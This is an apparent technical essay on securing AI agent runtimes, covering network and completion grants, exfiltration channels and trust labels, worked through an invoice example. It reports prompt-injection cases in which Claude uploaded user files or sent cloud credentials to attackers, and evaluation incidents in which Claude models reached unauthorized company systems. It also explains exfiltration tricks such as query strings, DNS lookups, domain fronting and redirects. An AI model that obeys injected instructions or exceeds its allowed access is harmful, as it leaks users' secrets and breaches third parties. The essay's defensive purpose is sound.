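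A Turn program requests a handle with an expression such as `grant identity::oauth("stripe")`. The handle contains the name of the payment company Stripe but no token. The program can't convert the handle to a string or JSON, or pass it to a tool that prints output. When the program uses the handle in a network request, the host looks up the real token in its environment variables and inserts it into the request's authorization header.

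Turn treats completion calls similarly. A small driver for each model provider translates the request into that provider's format. The driver is a WebAssembly module, a compiled program that runs in a sandbox, and the host gives it no functions for reaching the network, files or environment variables. The driver writes a placeholder where the API key belongs, and the host fills in the key and sends the request.

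The evidence that the token stays hidden is weak. Kizito ran four tests of identity handles, and all passed. They confirmed, among other things, that displaying a handle shows only `<identity stripe>` and that the program's memory contains the provider's name instead of the token. None of them runs a program that tries to extract the token.

Even if the token stays hidden, a step with the Stripe handle can make any request that the network function supports and Stripe accepts for that token. The runtime also has to restrict each token to the servers it is meant for. Otherwise a step could use the Stripe handle in a request to an attacker's address, and the host would send the token there. Kizito's rules for handles do not include this restriction.

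A server may also repeat a token in its reply. agentloop offers a redactor that replaces known secrets in logs, stored traces and final answers. It doesn't change the reply that the script receives, so the script could still pass the token on. Using the redactor also prevents agentloop from showing the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, because the redactor could miss a secret split across two pieces.

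### Where to put the check

Most of the checks so far have been in a language or its interpreter, but a runtime can also check at other boundaries. A WebAssembly module can reach the outside only through functions the host supplies. An isolate, which is a separate instance of a JavaScript engine with its own memory, can work in much the same way. An operating-system sandbox restricts a whole process. A network proxy, which forwards traffic, can refuse some of it.

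| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Language interpreter | The operation, its arguments and the step that requested it | Whatever an external program does once it starts |
| WebAssembly module or isolate | Each call to a function the host supplies | Which part of the code inside the sandbox caused the call |
| Operating system | Files, processes and connections, including those of external programs | What the data mean, and which step within a process made the request |
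| Network proxy | The destination of traffic that passes through it, and the content if the proxy can decrypt it | Local files, and traffic that takes another route |

Enforcing limits further from the programming language loses some distinctions. In the bibliography agent's case, an operating system can allow or forbid writes to the bibliography file, but it can't distinguish an entry that came from DBLP from one that the model invented. Zhou and colleagues note that an operating-system sandbox typically confines a process to a fixed set of directories, whereas a program can create, pass on and narrow capabilities as it runs. A capability can also represent something the operating system doesn't treat as a unit, such as all the files on one branch of a code repository.

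The outer boundaries cover programs that the language can't control. If an agent in TACIT starts an `sbt` build, an operating-system sandbox around both programs can still block a network connection. A proxy can also block it if a firewall blocks every other route. A hostile program can ignore a proxy that is set only through an environment variable.

A company could use several of these at once for the invoice step. The interpreter would allow only the three operations, the operating system would hide the configuration file, and the proxy would allow connections only to the supplier, the model provider and the ledger. A request would have to pass every check that applies to it, so a flaw in the interpreter would expose three hosts instead of the whole internet.

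### Where the guarantee ends

Coding agents often have to run external programs, such as compilers, test suites and version-control tools, as separate commands. According to Zhou and colleagues, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code typically control these commands with an operating-system sandbox around the process and a permission system that compares the text of each command with a list of patterns or asks the user to approve it.

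Matching text in this way is brittle because the shell, which interprets the commands, accepts many ways of writing the same action. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 bug report that Claude Code checked only the first part of some compound commands. Fixing the parser would not solve the whole problem, because a command can start an interpreter for another language. The action is then in the code that interpreter runs, and a matcher that parses only shell syntax can't determine what that code will do.

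Asking the user for approval doesn't solve this either. Someone who wants to let an agent edit one directory may have to approve a long command that changes a setting, runs a script and redirects its output to a log. To judge whether the command stays within the directory, the user has to understand all of it and know what the script does. A `Path` token expresses the intended rule directly, but it restricts only file operations made through the library, so the sandbox still has to contain the compiler and the tests.

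A runtime can also enforce its rules correctly in an environment that isn't set up the way its developers believe. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during evaluations and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. One of these incidents was the PyPI case that Tan and colleagues cite.

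The prompts in the other two also stated that the models had no internet access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the exercises, knew that the machines were connected. The statement in the prompt was only input to the model, so it had no effect on the network. It may have made matters worse, because a model that believes it is offline has reason to mistake a real system for part of the exercise. In two runs, Claude wrongly concluded that the evaluators had included a real company on purpose.

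Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) dates the earliest cases to April. Anthropic was able to discover what had happened from its records, but only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

Evaluators can guard against unintended network access by starting from an environment with no network connection and adding only the routes that an exercise needs. Before each run, the runtime can try to reach several outside addresses from inside the environment and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. This test can miss an open route to an address it didn't try, but it would probably detect a machine with ordinary internet access.

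## What a permission to fetch allows

After the runtime closes every route the invoice step doesn't need, the step can still fetch a page from the supplier. How much this allows depends on which parts of the request the grant fixes. An HTTP request has a scheme (`http` or `https`), a host, a port, a method, a path that may end in a query, headers and sometimes a body. Before the request goes out, a DNS lookup turns the host's name into a numeric address. The server may answer with a redirect, which tells the client to repeat the request at another URL. If a hostile page steers the step, the page's author can choose whatever the grant leaves open.

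### The fields of a network grant

| Field | A narrow setting for the supplier's page | What can go wrong if the grant leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Over plain `http`, anyone on the network path can read the request and alter the invoice |
| Host | `supplier.example` | The step can send data to any server on the internet |
| Port | 443 | The step can reach other services on the same machine, such as a database |
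| Method | GET | The step can change or delete records on the server |
| Path and query | `/invoice` | The step can use every function the host offers and write data into the address |
| Headers | Only those the runtime sets | The step can log in to an attacker's account or hide data in a header |
| Body | None | The step can upload whole files |
| Redirects | None | An allowed server can send the request on to a forbidden one |
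| Name resolution | The runtime connects to the exact address it checked | Whoever controls the name's DNS record can point it at another machine |
| Private addresses | None | The step can reach internal services that trust any caller inside the network |
| Response size | 1 megabyte | A huge reply can exhaust memory or make the next completion call expensive |
| Number of calls | 1 | The step can send data out in pieces or overload the server |

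The same host rule can mean different things in different tools. In GitHub's firewall for its Copilot coding agent, an entry for `packages.contoso.corp` also allows all its subdomains, such as `prod.packages.contoso.corp`. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an exact host matches only itself, `*.example.com` matches the subdomains but not `example.com`, and `**.example.com` matches both. A list of exact hosts copied from Codex to Copilot would therefore allow their subdomains too. Some hosting companies give each customer a subdomain, so an entry that covers such a company's subdomains would admit any attacker who opens an account there.

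An allowed name can also lead to a machine the developer never meant to allow. Someone who controls the DNS record of `supplier.example` could point it at 169.254.169.254, the address where many cloud machines can read their own settings and sometimes credentials. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands now looks up each allowed name and refuses the connection if it leads only to local addresses like this one. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.284, the sandbox connected to whatever address the lookup returned.

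Codex makes a similar check, which OpenAI describes as best-effort. An attacker can change the DNS record between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. To prevent this, the runtime has to connect to the numeric address it checked. Claude Code's proxy will connect to an allowed intranet name that resolves to an address in the 10.0.0.0/8 range, where the company's ledger might be, but Codex by default blocks names that resolve to private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist.

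A DNS lookup can itself leak data. A step that can look up invented names can put a password in one, and the query will carry it to the server that answers for that domain. Claude Code had a flaw of this kind until Anthropic fixed it in June 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*. The runtime should therefore check a name before looking it up.

Redirects also need to be checked, because ordinary HTTP clients follow them automatically. Some sites have an address that redirects to any URL in its query, and a step could use such a site to pass data to a host outside its grant. The runtime can prevent this by checking each redirect as a new request.

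### Two ways to name a host

Scarab, an agent runtime, writes each permission as a short string. According to Scarab-Runtime's *Capability Reference*, `net.connect:<host>:<port>` allows a connection to one port on one host, so an agent would need `net.connect:supplier.example:443` to fetch the supplier's page. That permission does not restrict the request's method, path, headers or body. `net.fetch:*` allows HTTP requests to any address, but Scarab reserves it for agents ranked `trusted` or higher, whatever their manifests declare.

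On paper, that safeguard has a gap, because Scarab-Runtime lists no minimum rank for `net.connect:*:443`. This string allows a connection to any host on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS, so an agent with it could reach most of what `net.fetch:*` covers. The string `net.local` allows access to the agent's own machine and the whole local network, so a developer who grants it for the ledger also exposes every other internal service. Scarab's built-in `web.fetch` tool limits the method to GET, but the string that permits the tool cannot include a host.

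safescript, a small language for agent programs now at version 0.1.0, puts the host in the program. Its `httpRequest` operation accepts the host only as a string literal, which means text written out in the source code. The other fields can be variables:

```
getPage = (path: string) => {
  page = httpRequest({
    host: "supplier.example",
    method: "GET",
    path: path
  })
  return page
}
```

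The function's signature, which safescript computes from this source alone, lists `supplier.example` as the only host and records that the parameter `path` flows to it. If the host could be a variable, its value might come from a page fetched during the run, and nobody could tell before the run which hosts the function would contact.

The literal rule, like TACIT's host lists, doesn't stop a model that writes the program from naming an attacker's host. The host would then appear in the signature, and the runtime could compare it with the grant and refuse to start the program, but safescript leaves that check to the application. Its `perms` blocks cover imported code, and the build fails if an update to an imported function contacts a new host or sends a secret somewhere new.

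Two fields, the number of calls and the redirect, still need a check at run time. safescript has no loops or recursion, but a program can apply a fetching function to every element of an array, so the number of calls depends on the array's length. TACIT doesn't limit the rate of calls either, and Odersky and colleagues leave such a limit to future work. In safescript, the application supplies the function that sends the request. The usage example passes in the platform's standard `fetch`, which follows redirects by default. Unless safescript or the application turns this off, a request can end up at a host that isn't in the signature.

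### A GET request sends data too

A step with permission to make GET requests can send data to the server if the step writes the address. If it requests `https://supplier.example/invoice?note=` followed by a password, anyone who can read the supplier's server log can read the password. Developers often call this permission read-only because, by convention, GET changes nothing on the server.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report with an instruction for Codex to run a script that sends the latest commit to an outside server by POST. The cloud version of Codex can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which would block that request. A revised script could put the same text in the query string of a GET request, which would go through if the host was allowed.

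The amount of information a request can carry depends on how many addresses the step can choose from. With k possible addresses, one request carries at most log₂ k bits, and n requests carry at most n × log₂ k bits.

Suppose a step has read a random 256-bit key and can write any query it likes. Letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore make 64 characters, so each carries 6 bits, and the key fits into 43 characters of a single request. A query of 2,000 characters could carry 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes.

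Suppose the grant lists eight fixed addresses and each request must go to one of them. Each request then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so sending the 256-bit key takes 86 requests. If the grant also allows only one request, whoever sees it learns 3 bits of the key, which leaves 2²⁵³ possible keys.

Short secrets get much less protection. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, and five requests are enough to send it. One request can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company plans to drop a supplier. An example program in safescript's documentation sends its data to one host if a number exceeds a threshold and to another if it doesn't. Both hosts appear in the signature, but the choice of host reveals to the recipient whether the number exceeded the threshold.

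The calculation leaves out some of what an observer can learn. A step that may also send nothing has nine options instead of eight, and the timing of its requests can also carry information. But only someone who can see which address the step requests, such as the server's owner, can receive the data. If ordinary code fixes the address and time of the request before the step reads anything private, the request reveals nothing about the private data.

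### When an allowed host delivers the data

A list of allowed hosts works only if data sent to those hosts stays with people the company trusts. Many hosts serve thousands of unrelated customers, and an attacker can be one of them.

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious document could get Claude to upload a user's data to Anthropic's own file service using the attacker's key, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. The files then appeared in the attacker's account, up to 30 megabytes at a time. Sending that much at three bits per request would take 80 million requests. Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue, but later told Rehberger that the vulnerability was in scope for its disclosure program.

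Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the same weakness in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. A file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key. Claude read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to `api.anthropic.com`. The proxy allowed the requests because its allowlist included that host, which the product needed to work. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a capability grant that covers every function the host offers.

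Anthropic's fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that machine, so a request with the attacker's key fails. Anthropic's servers couldn't have made this check, because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request. The proxy also blocks headers that would make the server fetch another address itself, because that fetch would start outside the virtual machine, where the proxy can't control it.

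In this case the grant named the right host but didn't limit which account the request could use. The account may appear in a header, the path or the body, depending on the service, and a grant for a shared host has to limit it wherever it appears.

Relying on the model to refuse would be risky. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A list of allowed hosts that left out that server would have stopped all 24, but it would not have helped if the prompt had named a file-sharing service on the list.

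### Host lists in coding agents

Coding agents have to download packages, so their makers offer ready-made lists of allowed hosts. Codex's cloud version blocks internet access by default while the agent works. A developer who turns it on can start from an empty list, allow everything, or use OpenAI's preset of about 70 domains. The preset includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `bitbucket.org`, where anyone can open an account and store files. If all HTTP methods are allowed, a step could upload a company's code to any of these sites.

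Copilot's firewall is on by default and allows requests to package registries, container registries and certificate authorities. When it blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that an organization's administrators can set the list of allowed hosts for all repositories and stop individual repositories from adding to it. GitHub warns that the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. Requests from MCP servers don't pass through it, and sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

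Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, its list of allowed hosts starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks before a shell command contacts a new host. An entry without a port allows every port on that host. The list doesn't apply to Claude Code's own web-fetching tool or to local MCP servers, which run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that broad entries such as `github.com` can allow data exfiltration.

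OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, can make grants much narrower. Each grant lists a destination and the programs that may reach it, and a request has to match both. In NVIDIA's example, `curl` may send GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests to `api.github.com` on port 443, and the sandbox denies everything else. According to NVIDIA's reference, OpenShell also rejects a bare `*` or `*.com` as a host when it loads the policy.

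A convenient preset can undo these limits. NVIDIA's setup for personal use includes a rule with no host specified, which permits connections on ports 80 and 443 to any host whose addresses fall in the allowed ranges. NVIDIA acknowledges that this lets the agent send workspace data, or any credentials it can see, to an arbitrary service without asking anyone.

### Narrowing the grant

The runtime can fix most of the address and let the step fill in only a small part. For invoices, the template might be `https://supplier.example/invoices/{number}`. A slot for any six digits has a million possible values and can carry about 20 bits of information. If the runtime accepts only the numbers of eight open invoices, the slot can carry 3 bits, and if only one invoice is open, it carries none.

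The runtime has to encode characters such as `/` and `?` in the slot, or the step could use them to extend the path or add a query. Copilot's firewall accepts path-prefix rules such as `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/`, which fixes the scheme, the host and the start of the path. A checker for such rules must resolve any `..` before it compares paths, because a server may treat `/project-1/../project-2` as `/project-2`. Even then, a step can put any data it likes in the path after the prefix.

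Credentials need a limit on where they can be sent. In Claude Code, a user can mask a token so that shell commands see only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real token into requests to the hosts listed under `injectHosts`. Turn's identity handles lack this restriction. If the user leaves out `injectHosts`, the proxy inserts the token for every allowed host. The runtime also has to reject or remove any credential that the step supplies, because attaching the right one doesn't stop an attacker from using another, as happened in the Cowork case.

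Most of these checks require the runtime to read the whole request, but HTTPS encrypts everything except the destination. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the host name the client asks for. Anthropic notes that code in the sandbox might use domain fronting, in which a client opens a connection to an allowed host and then, inside the encrypted request, names another host served by the same provider. OpenShell's proxy can decrypt a request, check its method and path, and encrypt it again. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* can filter by path in the same way. Programs in the sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read every password sent through it. A runtime that builds each request itself can avoid this by checking the fields before encrypting them.

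TACIT has a single network capability that covers both GET and POST. It would be better split in two, because reading and writing should be separate permissions. Even then, an agent with only the read permission could change records on a few badly designed servers that do so in response to a GET, such as when someone opens a confirmation link.

The runtime can fix the address, account and invoice number for the POST to the ledger, and accept only a number as the amount. The step then could not upload a file or write to another account, but it could still submit the wrong amount.

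## What a permission to call a model allows

The amount in the POST to the ledger comes from a completion call. So far the invoice step's grant describes that call only as one completion with no tools. It doesn't specify whose model reads the invoice, what else the prompt contains, how much the call may cost or what form the answer must take.

A completion call discloses the prompt to whoever runs the model. Many agent programs add the earlier conversation to each prompt, so a call can disclose text that has nothing to do with the question. The call also costs money. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. If the call includes tools, the model can request further effects. If a stranger wrote part of the prompt, they may have influenced the answer.

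### The parts of a completion grant

| Field | Setting for the invoice step | Risk if the grant leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One named model | The step can pick an expensive model, or one that follows injected instructions more readily |
| Operator | The company's own server, or one named provider | Confidential prices reach a company that never agreed to protect them |
| Account | The company's key, which the runtime adds | The prompt may end up in the logs of an attacker's account |
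| Context | A fixed instruction and the supplier's page | Passwords from earlier in the run go out with the prompt |
| Tools | None | The model can request effects while it reads a hostile page |
| Budget | One call with up to three retries, 5,000 tokens in and 20 out per request | A padded page or a loop can run up a large bill |
| Output | One number | The answer can contain instructions for the next model that reads it |

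The operator field has to refer to an actual machine, because "local" is often only a setting. Lex has separate effects for local and cloud models, but in version 0.9.6 a Lex program's local completions go to whatever address an environment variable contains. If an administrator changes that address to a rented server, the prompts go off-site without any change to a function's signature. The runtime should therefore check the address of a completion call as it would for a fetch call.

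The context field matters most in long runs. In Turn, every request to a model includes the agent's context window, which Kizito divides into standing instructions, up to 100 recent items and up to 200 older ones. If a Turn program adds a configuration file to its context and later asks for an invoice total, it sends the file to the provider along with the request. A developer can avoid this by making the call from a new Turn process, which starts with an empty context.

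A completion with tools starts another agent loop, so, as with sub-agents, the tools may not permit anything the calling step couldn't do itself. Some providers also run tools, such as web search, on their own servers. The runtime can't check each request such a tool makes, so it has to allow or refuse the tool before sending the prompt.

A grant that allows n requests, each with at most a input tokens and b output tokens, limits the step's spending to n(ap + bq), where p and q are the provider's prices per input token and output token.

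An attacker can make the invoice step expensive by padding the page with invisible text. A page of one megabyte, the limit in the fetch grant, is about 250,000 tokens. At 3 euros per million input tokens and 15 euros per million output tokens, one request and three retries cost about 3 euros per invoice, even if each answer is at most 20 tokens long. Limiting the input to 5,000 tokens reduces this to about 6 cents. If a page exceeds the limit, the runtime should refuse it rather than cut it short, because cutting it would let the attacker choose which part of the invoice is left out of the model's input.

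### One model plans and another reads

A model without tools can't act on what it reads, but an agent usually needs to act on the model's answer. If a second model with tools reads that answer, the hidden line on the invoice can still reach the second model, because the line can include an instruction for the first model to repeat it.

The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to keep such text from the model that acts. A privileged model takes the user's request and has tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

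1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks it to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email but doesn't show it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the prompt to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
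5. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model chooses every action without reading a word of the email, so the email can't change which actions it chooses.

Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. With eight categories, the email's author can convey at most 3 bits to the privileged model, which is too little for a new instruction. But if the categories are "pay" and "don't pay", a single bit decides whether the supplier gets the money.

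The pattern protects the plan better than it protects the data. In the invoice case, the privileged model would instruct the controller to post `$VAR2` to the ledger even if `$VAR2` wrongly contained 18,400. The model couldn't detect the error because it never receives the number. CaMeL, which Willison credits with fixing a flaw in his design, also checks which values each operation receives.

Showing the answer to the user can also leak data. Willison describes an injected instruction that makes a model output an image link with private data in its address. When the user's program displays the image, it requests that address, which sends the data to the attacker. This works even if the quarantined model has no network permission. The output field should cover display too, for example by requiring plain text or by allowing links and images only from approved addresses. Plain text can still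 leak data if the user follows an instruction in it to copy an encoded password into a website.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

### Private data in a wrapper

In Willison's pattern, the danger comes from the text and the planning model is trustworthy. In TACIT, Odersky and colleagues also deal with an untrustworthy planner, assuming that the cloud model writing the agent's code may be working for an attacker. They trust a second model, which typically runs locally, to read private documents. The cloud model has to work with these documents without seeing their contents.

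Suppose a company asks its agent for the payment terms in a confidential contract. The cloud model could write this program:

```scala
val terms = requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val contract = readClassified("/contracts/private/acme.txt")
  val cleaned = contract.map(text => text.trim)
  chat("List the payment terms.", cleaned)
}
println(terms)
```

The function `readClassified` returns the contract inside a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. Converting the wrapper to text gives only `Classified(****)`. The wrapper has a method that reveals its contents, but calling it requires the `CanAccess` capability, which the agent doesn't have.

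The program processes the text by passing a function to `map`, which applies it inside the wrapper and wraps the result. Here the function trims whitespace from both ends. `map` accepts only functions with an empty capture set, so the compiler would reject one that also saved the text to a file. The function can't open a new network block either, because `requestNetwork` requires a capability for input and output.

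The program then calls the trusted model through `chat`, which has two versions. One takes ordinary text and returns ordinary text. The other takes a wrapped message and lets the trusted model read the contents, but wraps the answer so that the cloud model can't use the trusted model to unwrap the contract.

Finally, `println` writes to two output channels. The user's terminal shows the payment terms, while the channel that feeds the cloud model's context receives only `Classified(****)`. For ordinary values, both channels carry the same text.

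This protection also covers follow-up questions. The file capability ended with its block, but `terms` is still available as a wrapped value. If the agent's next program computes the length of `terms` and prints it, the user sees a number and the cloud model again receives only asterisks. The cloud model therefore can't recover the contract by printing its length, then its first letter, and so on.

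A function inside `map` could be written to reveal something about the contract by failing if a certain word appears. TACIT turns such failures into ordinary values, which it can wrap as well. Odersky and colleagues don't cover timing. A function could run for longer if the word appears, which would reveal one bit to anyone who can measure the delay.

The wrapper's protection also depends on which model `chat` reaches. Calling `chat` requires no capability, so a program can apparently call even the ordinary version inside `map`, on unwrapped text. If an administrator switched the setting from the trusted local model to a cloud provider, the contract would go to that provider and every program would still pass the type checker.

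The wrapper can also keep text written by strangers away from the planning model, as in Willison's pattern. For one set of test tasks, Odersky and colleagues wrapped emails and web pages as well as private files. If TACIT wrapped the supplier's page, the cloud model would not read the hidden line, but the trusted model would, so the total could still be wrong. The invoice step also couldn't finish, because the total would be wrapped and TACIT's `httpPost` accepts only ordinary text. Someone would have to add a ledger function that accepts wrapped totals and take responsibility for deciding which ones may reach the ledger.

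### What a typed answer guarantees

The output field of the invoice grant requires a number. Turn has a language construct for such requirements, which Kizito calls typed inference. A developer declares a structure and asks a model to fill it in:

```
struct Invoice { total: Num, currency: Str }
let bill = infer Invoice { prompt }
```

The compiler turns the structure into a JSON Schema, a standard description of what data must contain. Here the schema requires a numeric field `total` and a text field `currency`. When the program reaches `infer`, the runtime pauses it, sends the prompt, the context and the schema to the model, and checks the reply against the schema. If the reply fails, the runtime sends the model the validation error and asks again, by default up to three times. If every attempt fails, the program gets an error that it can handle.

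Kizito proves that if `infer` finishes without an error, every declared field has a value of its declared type. The proof is short and assumes that the validator works correctly. The result guarantees that `bill.total` is a number, so the next line of the program can't fail from receiving text instead.

The guarantee covers only the form of the answer. The schema accepts 18,400 as well as 1,840, and it would also accept -7. The `currency` field can contain any text, including an instruction for the next model that reads it. Kizito's schema checks lists even more loosely, since it requires a list but doesn't restrict the items. A completion that reads untrusted text is therefore much safer if it returns a number or one of a few fixed values instead of free text.

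Ordinary code can check more than the type. It could reject any total above 5,000 euros, which would catch 18,400, but an attacker who guessed the limit could ask for 4,999. Comparing the total with the company's own purchase order would be better, because whoever edits the supplier's page can't edit the order.

Turn also has a `confidence` operator, which returns the model's reported certainty as a number between 0 and 1. Where possible, the runtime derives this number from the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. In Kizito's example, three agents assess an investment, and if one analyst's confidence falls below 0.7, the program replaces that analyst's verdict with a fixed one. If a provider reports no certainty, the runtime uses 0.5, so a program with this threshold would always use the fixed verdict.

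Confidence scores are a poor defense against injection. A model that uses the hidden line may give the total of 18,400 a high score because it is clearly written on the page. When a program adds two answers, Turn multiplies their scores, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4. This makes sense if errors in the two answers are independent, but one hostile page can corrupt both.

### Completions for plugins

Permission to call a model often goes to code that someone else wrote. OpenClaw, an agent platform, lets plugins request completions through the host program, which chooses the model and supplies the credentials. Plugins that assemble an agent's context receive an `llm.complete` function tied to the current session. Its calls use that session's agent and don't silently switch to the default agent, which might have a different model or account.

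The operator can set the grant for each plugin separately. By default, a plugin can't choose its own model, but `allowModelOverride` permits this and `allowedModels` limits the choice. That list doesn't cover completions that use the host's default model, so `allowedCompletionModels` applies a separate limit to every completion. A plugin needs further permission to make a completion as another agent and, in isolated mode, to choose which stored login is charged for the call.

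Isolated mode grants permissions similar to the quarantined model's. The plugin may send exactly one user message, and the host starts a fresh context and gives the model no tools. If the configured software doesn't support this mode, the call fails before the model receives the prompt. An isolated call never falls back to contacting the provider directly.

The budget has less protection because OpenClaw treats a plugin's `maxTokens` value as advisory, so the model software may ignore it. The host reports token use and estimated cost with the result if it can, but that is too late to prevent the spending.

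### Completions for tool servers

In the Model Context Protocol, a tool server can request a completion from the client, the program that connected to it. The protocol calls this sampling. A server that looks up invoices could use sampling to summarize an invoice without its own API key. The client chooses the model and pays for the call.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes the current procedure. The client calls one of the server's tools. If the server needs a completion, it replies that it requires more input and includes the prompt. The client runs the completion and calls the tool again with the answer attached. If the user refuses, the client doesn't have to call again, because the server isn't waiting for a reply.

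The specification gives the client control over most fields of the grant. The server can suggest a model, but the client makes the final choice. The client may change or ignore the server's system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and doesn't have to report this. It must respect the server's `maxTokens` value, which limits only the length of the answer. The specification recommends a limit on the rate of requests but doesn't require one.

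The context field was the most dangerous because a server could use it to request that the client include information from every connected server. A hostile server could then have prompted the model to repeat the other servers' information. The specification now discourages such requests, and the client may ignore them. By default, no context is added.

According to Model Context Protocol (2025), servers have been able to attach tools to these requests since the November 2025 revision, provided the client has declared that it supports this. The server defines and runs the tools, so the client's model chooses actions that the client doesn't perform. The client can still inspect the proposed calls before returning them.

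The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a sampling request, edit the prompt and review the answer. In its own example, a question about the weather in Paris and London requires a human to approve the request, the tool calls, the follow-up request and the final answer. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and needing four approvals for one question would encourage that habit.

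The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecated sampling. It remains in the specification for at least twelve months, but new programs should not adopt it. Server developers should instead call a model provider directly with their own API key, according to the protocol's *Sampling* page for TypeScript developers.

When a server calls a model directly, the client saves money and its other context stays out of the prompt. But the client no longer controls which model reads the data it sends to the server, and the user can no longer inspect the prompt. If the server runs on the company's own machine, the runtime can restrict the server's network access to one provider's host. The runtime would also have to decrypt the traffic to check the model, context or tools in a request.

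## Marking what comes back as trusted or untrusted

The runtime uses a trust label to decide whether to rely on the answer from a completion call, and it keeps that label where the model can't access it. The limits on the call don't help with this decision, because 1,840 and 18,400 are both valid numbers. The label records which sources may have influenced the answer (its integrity) and who may see it (its confidentiality).

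### The order of labels

The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. Their order is written T ⊑ U and read as "T may flow to U". A program may use trusted data wherever untrusted data is allowed, but not the reverse. For example, an archive of downloaded pages can also store a developer's note, but a payment shouldn't take its account number from a downloaded page.

When a program computes a value from several inputs, the value gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the lowest label that all the inputs may flow to. T ⊔ T is T, but T ⊔ U is U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

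Confidentiality labels work the same way, with public below secret. Anything a program computes partly from a secret is secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) combines both kinds in one label, a set that can contain U for untrusted and S for secret. The empty set, {}, means trusted and public. Data may flow from one label to another if the second set contains everything in the first. The join is the union, so {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S}.

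Labels can also hold more detail. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of permitted readers as labels. If accounting and purchasing may read an invoice, and purchasing and legal may read the contract, only purchasing may read a summary of both. The join of two labels is their intersection, because another source can remove readers but never add them.

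### Labels for the two calls

A fetched page takes the label that the runtime's settings give its host. Trusting a host means trusting everyone who can write to it. A company might therefore label its own ledger trusted and `supplier.example` untrusted. It should also label `github.com` untrusted, however reputable its owner, because anyone can post there.

Sometimes the host's label isn't enough. If a step puts a confidential project name in the address, the server may repeat the name in its reply, so the reply should be secret too. A hostile page might also influence which page of the company's own wiki the step fetches next. The wiki's text may be reliable, but an attacker has chosen it. The runtime can cover both cases by joining the host's label with the label of the request.

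The rule for a completion call is:

label(answer) = label(prompt) ⊔ label(context)

The context is everything else the model receives, such as standing instructions, the earlier conversation and tool results. The rule includes all of it because the runtime can't determine which parts the model used. With an ordinary function, an analyzer can check the code for arguments that never affect the result. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline* that a model call has no such code to check. Existing analyses either treat the call as opaque, which loses every flow through it, or merge the labels of all the inputs, which is the safe choice.

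The rule assumes that the model adds no hostile influence of its own. Kolluri and colleagues assume this about the model that plans the agent's actions. The analyzer in DeepClause's *Static taint analysis for LLM agents* instead treats everything a model generates as untrusted, even if the developer wrote the whole prompt. A runtime can support either view by giving each model a label and adding it to the join. In TACIT, the cloud model's label would be U because that model may be working for an attacker.

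### The invoice, value by value

Suppose the invoice step also compares the total with the company's purchase order. The supplier's prices are public, but the company keeps its orders secret:

```
page   = fetch(url)
total  = complete(instruction, page)
order  = read_order(supplier)
excess = total - order
if excess > 0 { status = "query" } else { status = "pay" }
```

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
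| `url`, `instruction`, `supplier` | The developer's code | {} |
| `page` | A fetch from the supplier's host | {U} |
| `total` | A completion over `instruction` and `page` | {} ⊔ {U} = {U} |
| `order` | The company's purchasing records | {S} |
| `excess` | `total` and `order` | {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S} |
| `status` | A constant that depends on a test of `excess` | {U, S} |

The total is untrusted whether the model returns 1,840 or 18,400, because the label depends on the sources, not on whether the answer is right. The label would be the same even if the page contained nothing misleading. Requiring the total to be a number, or rejecting totals above 5,000 euros, doesn't change the label either.

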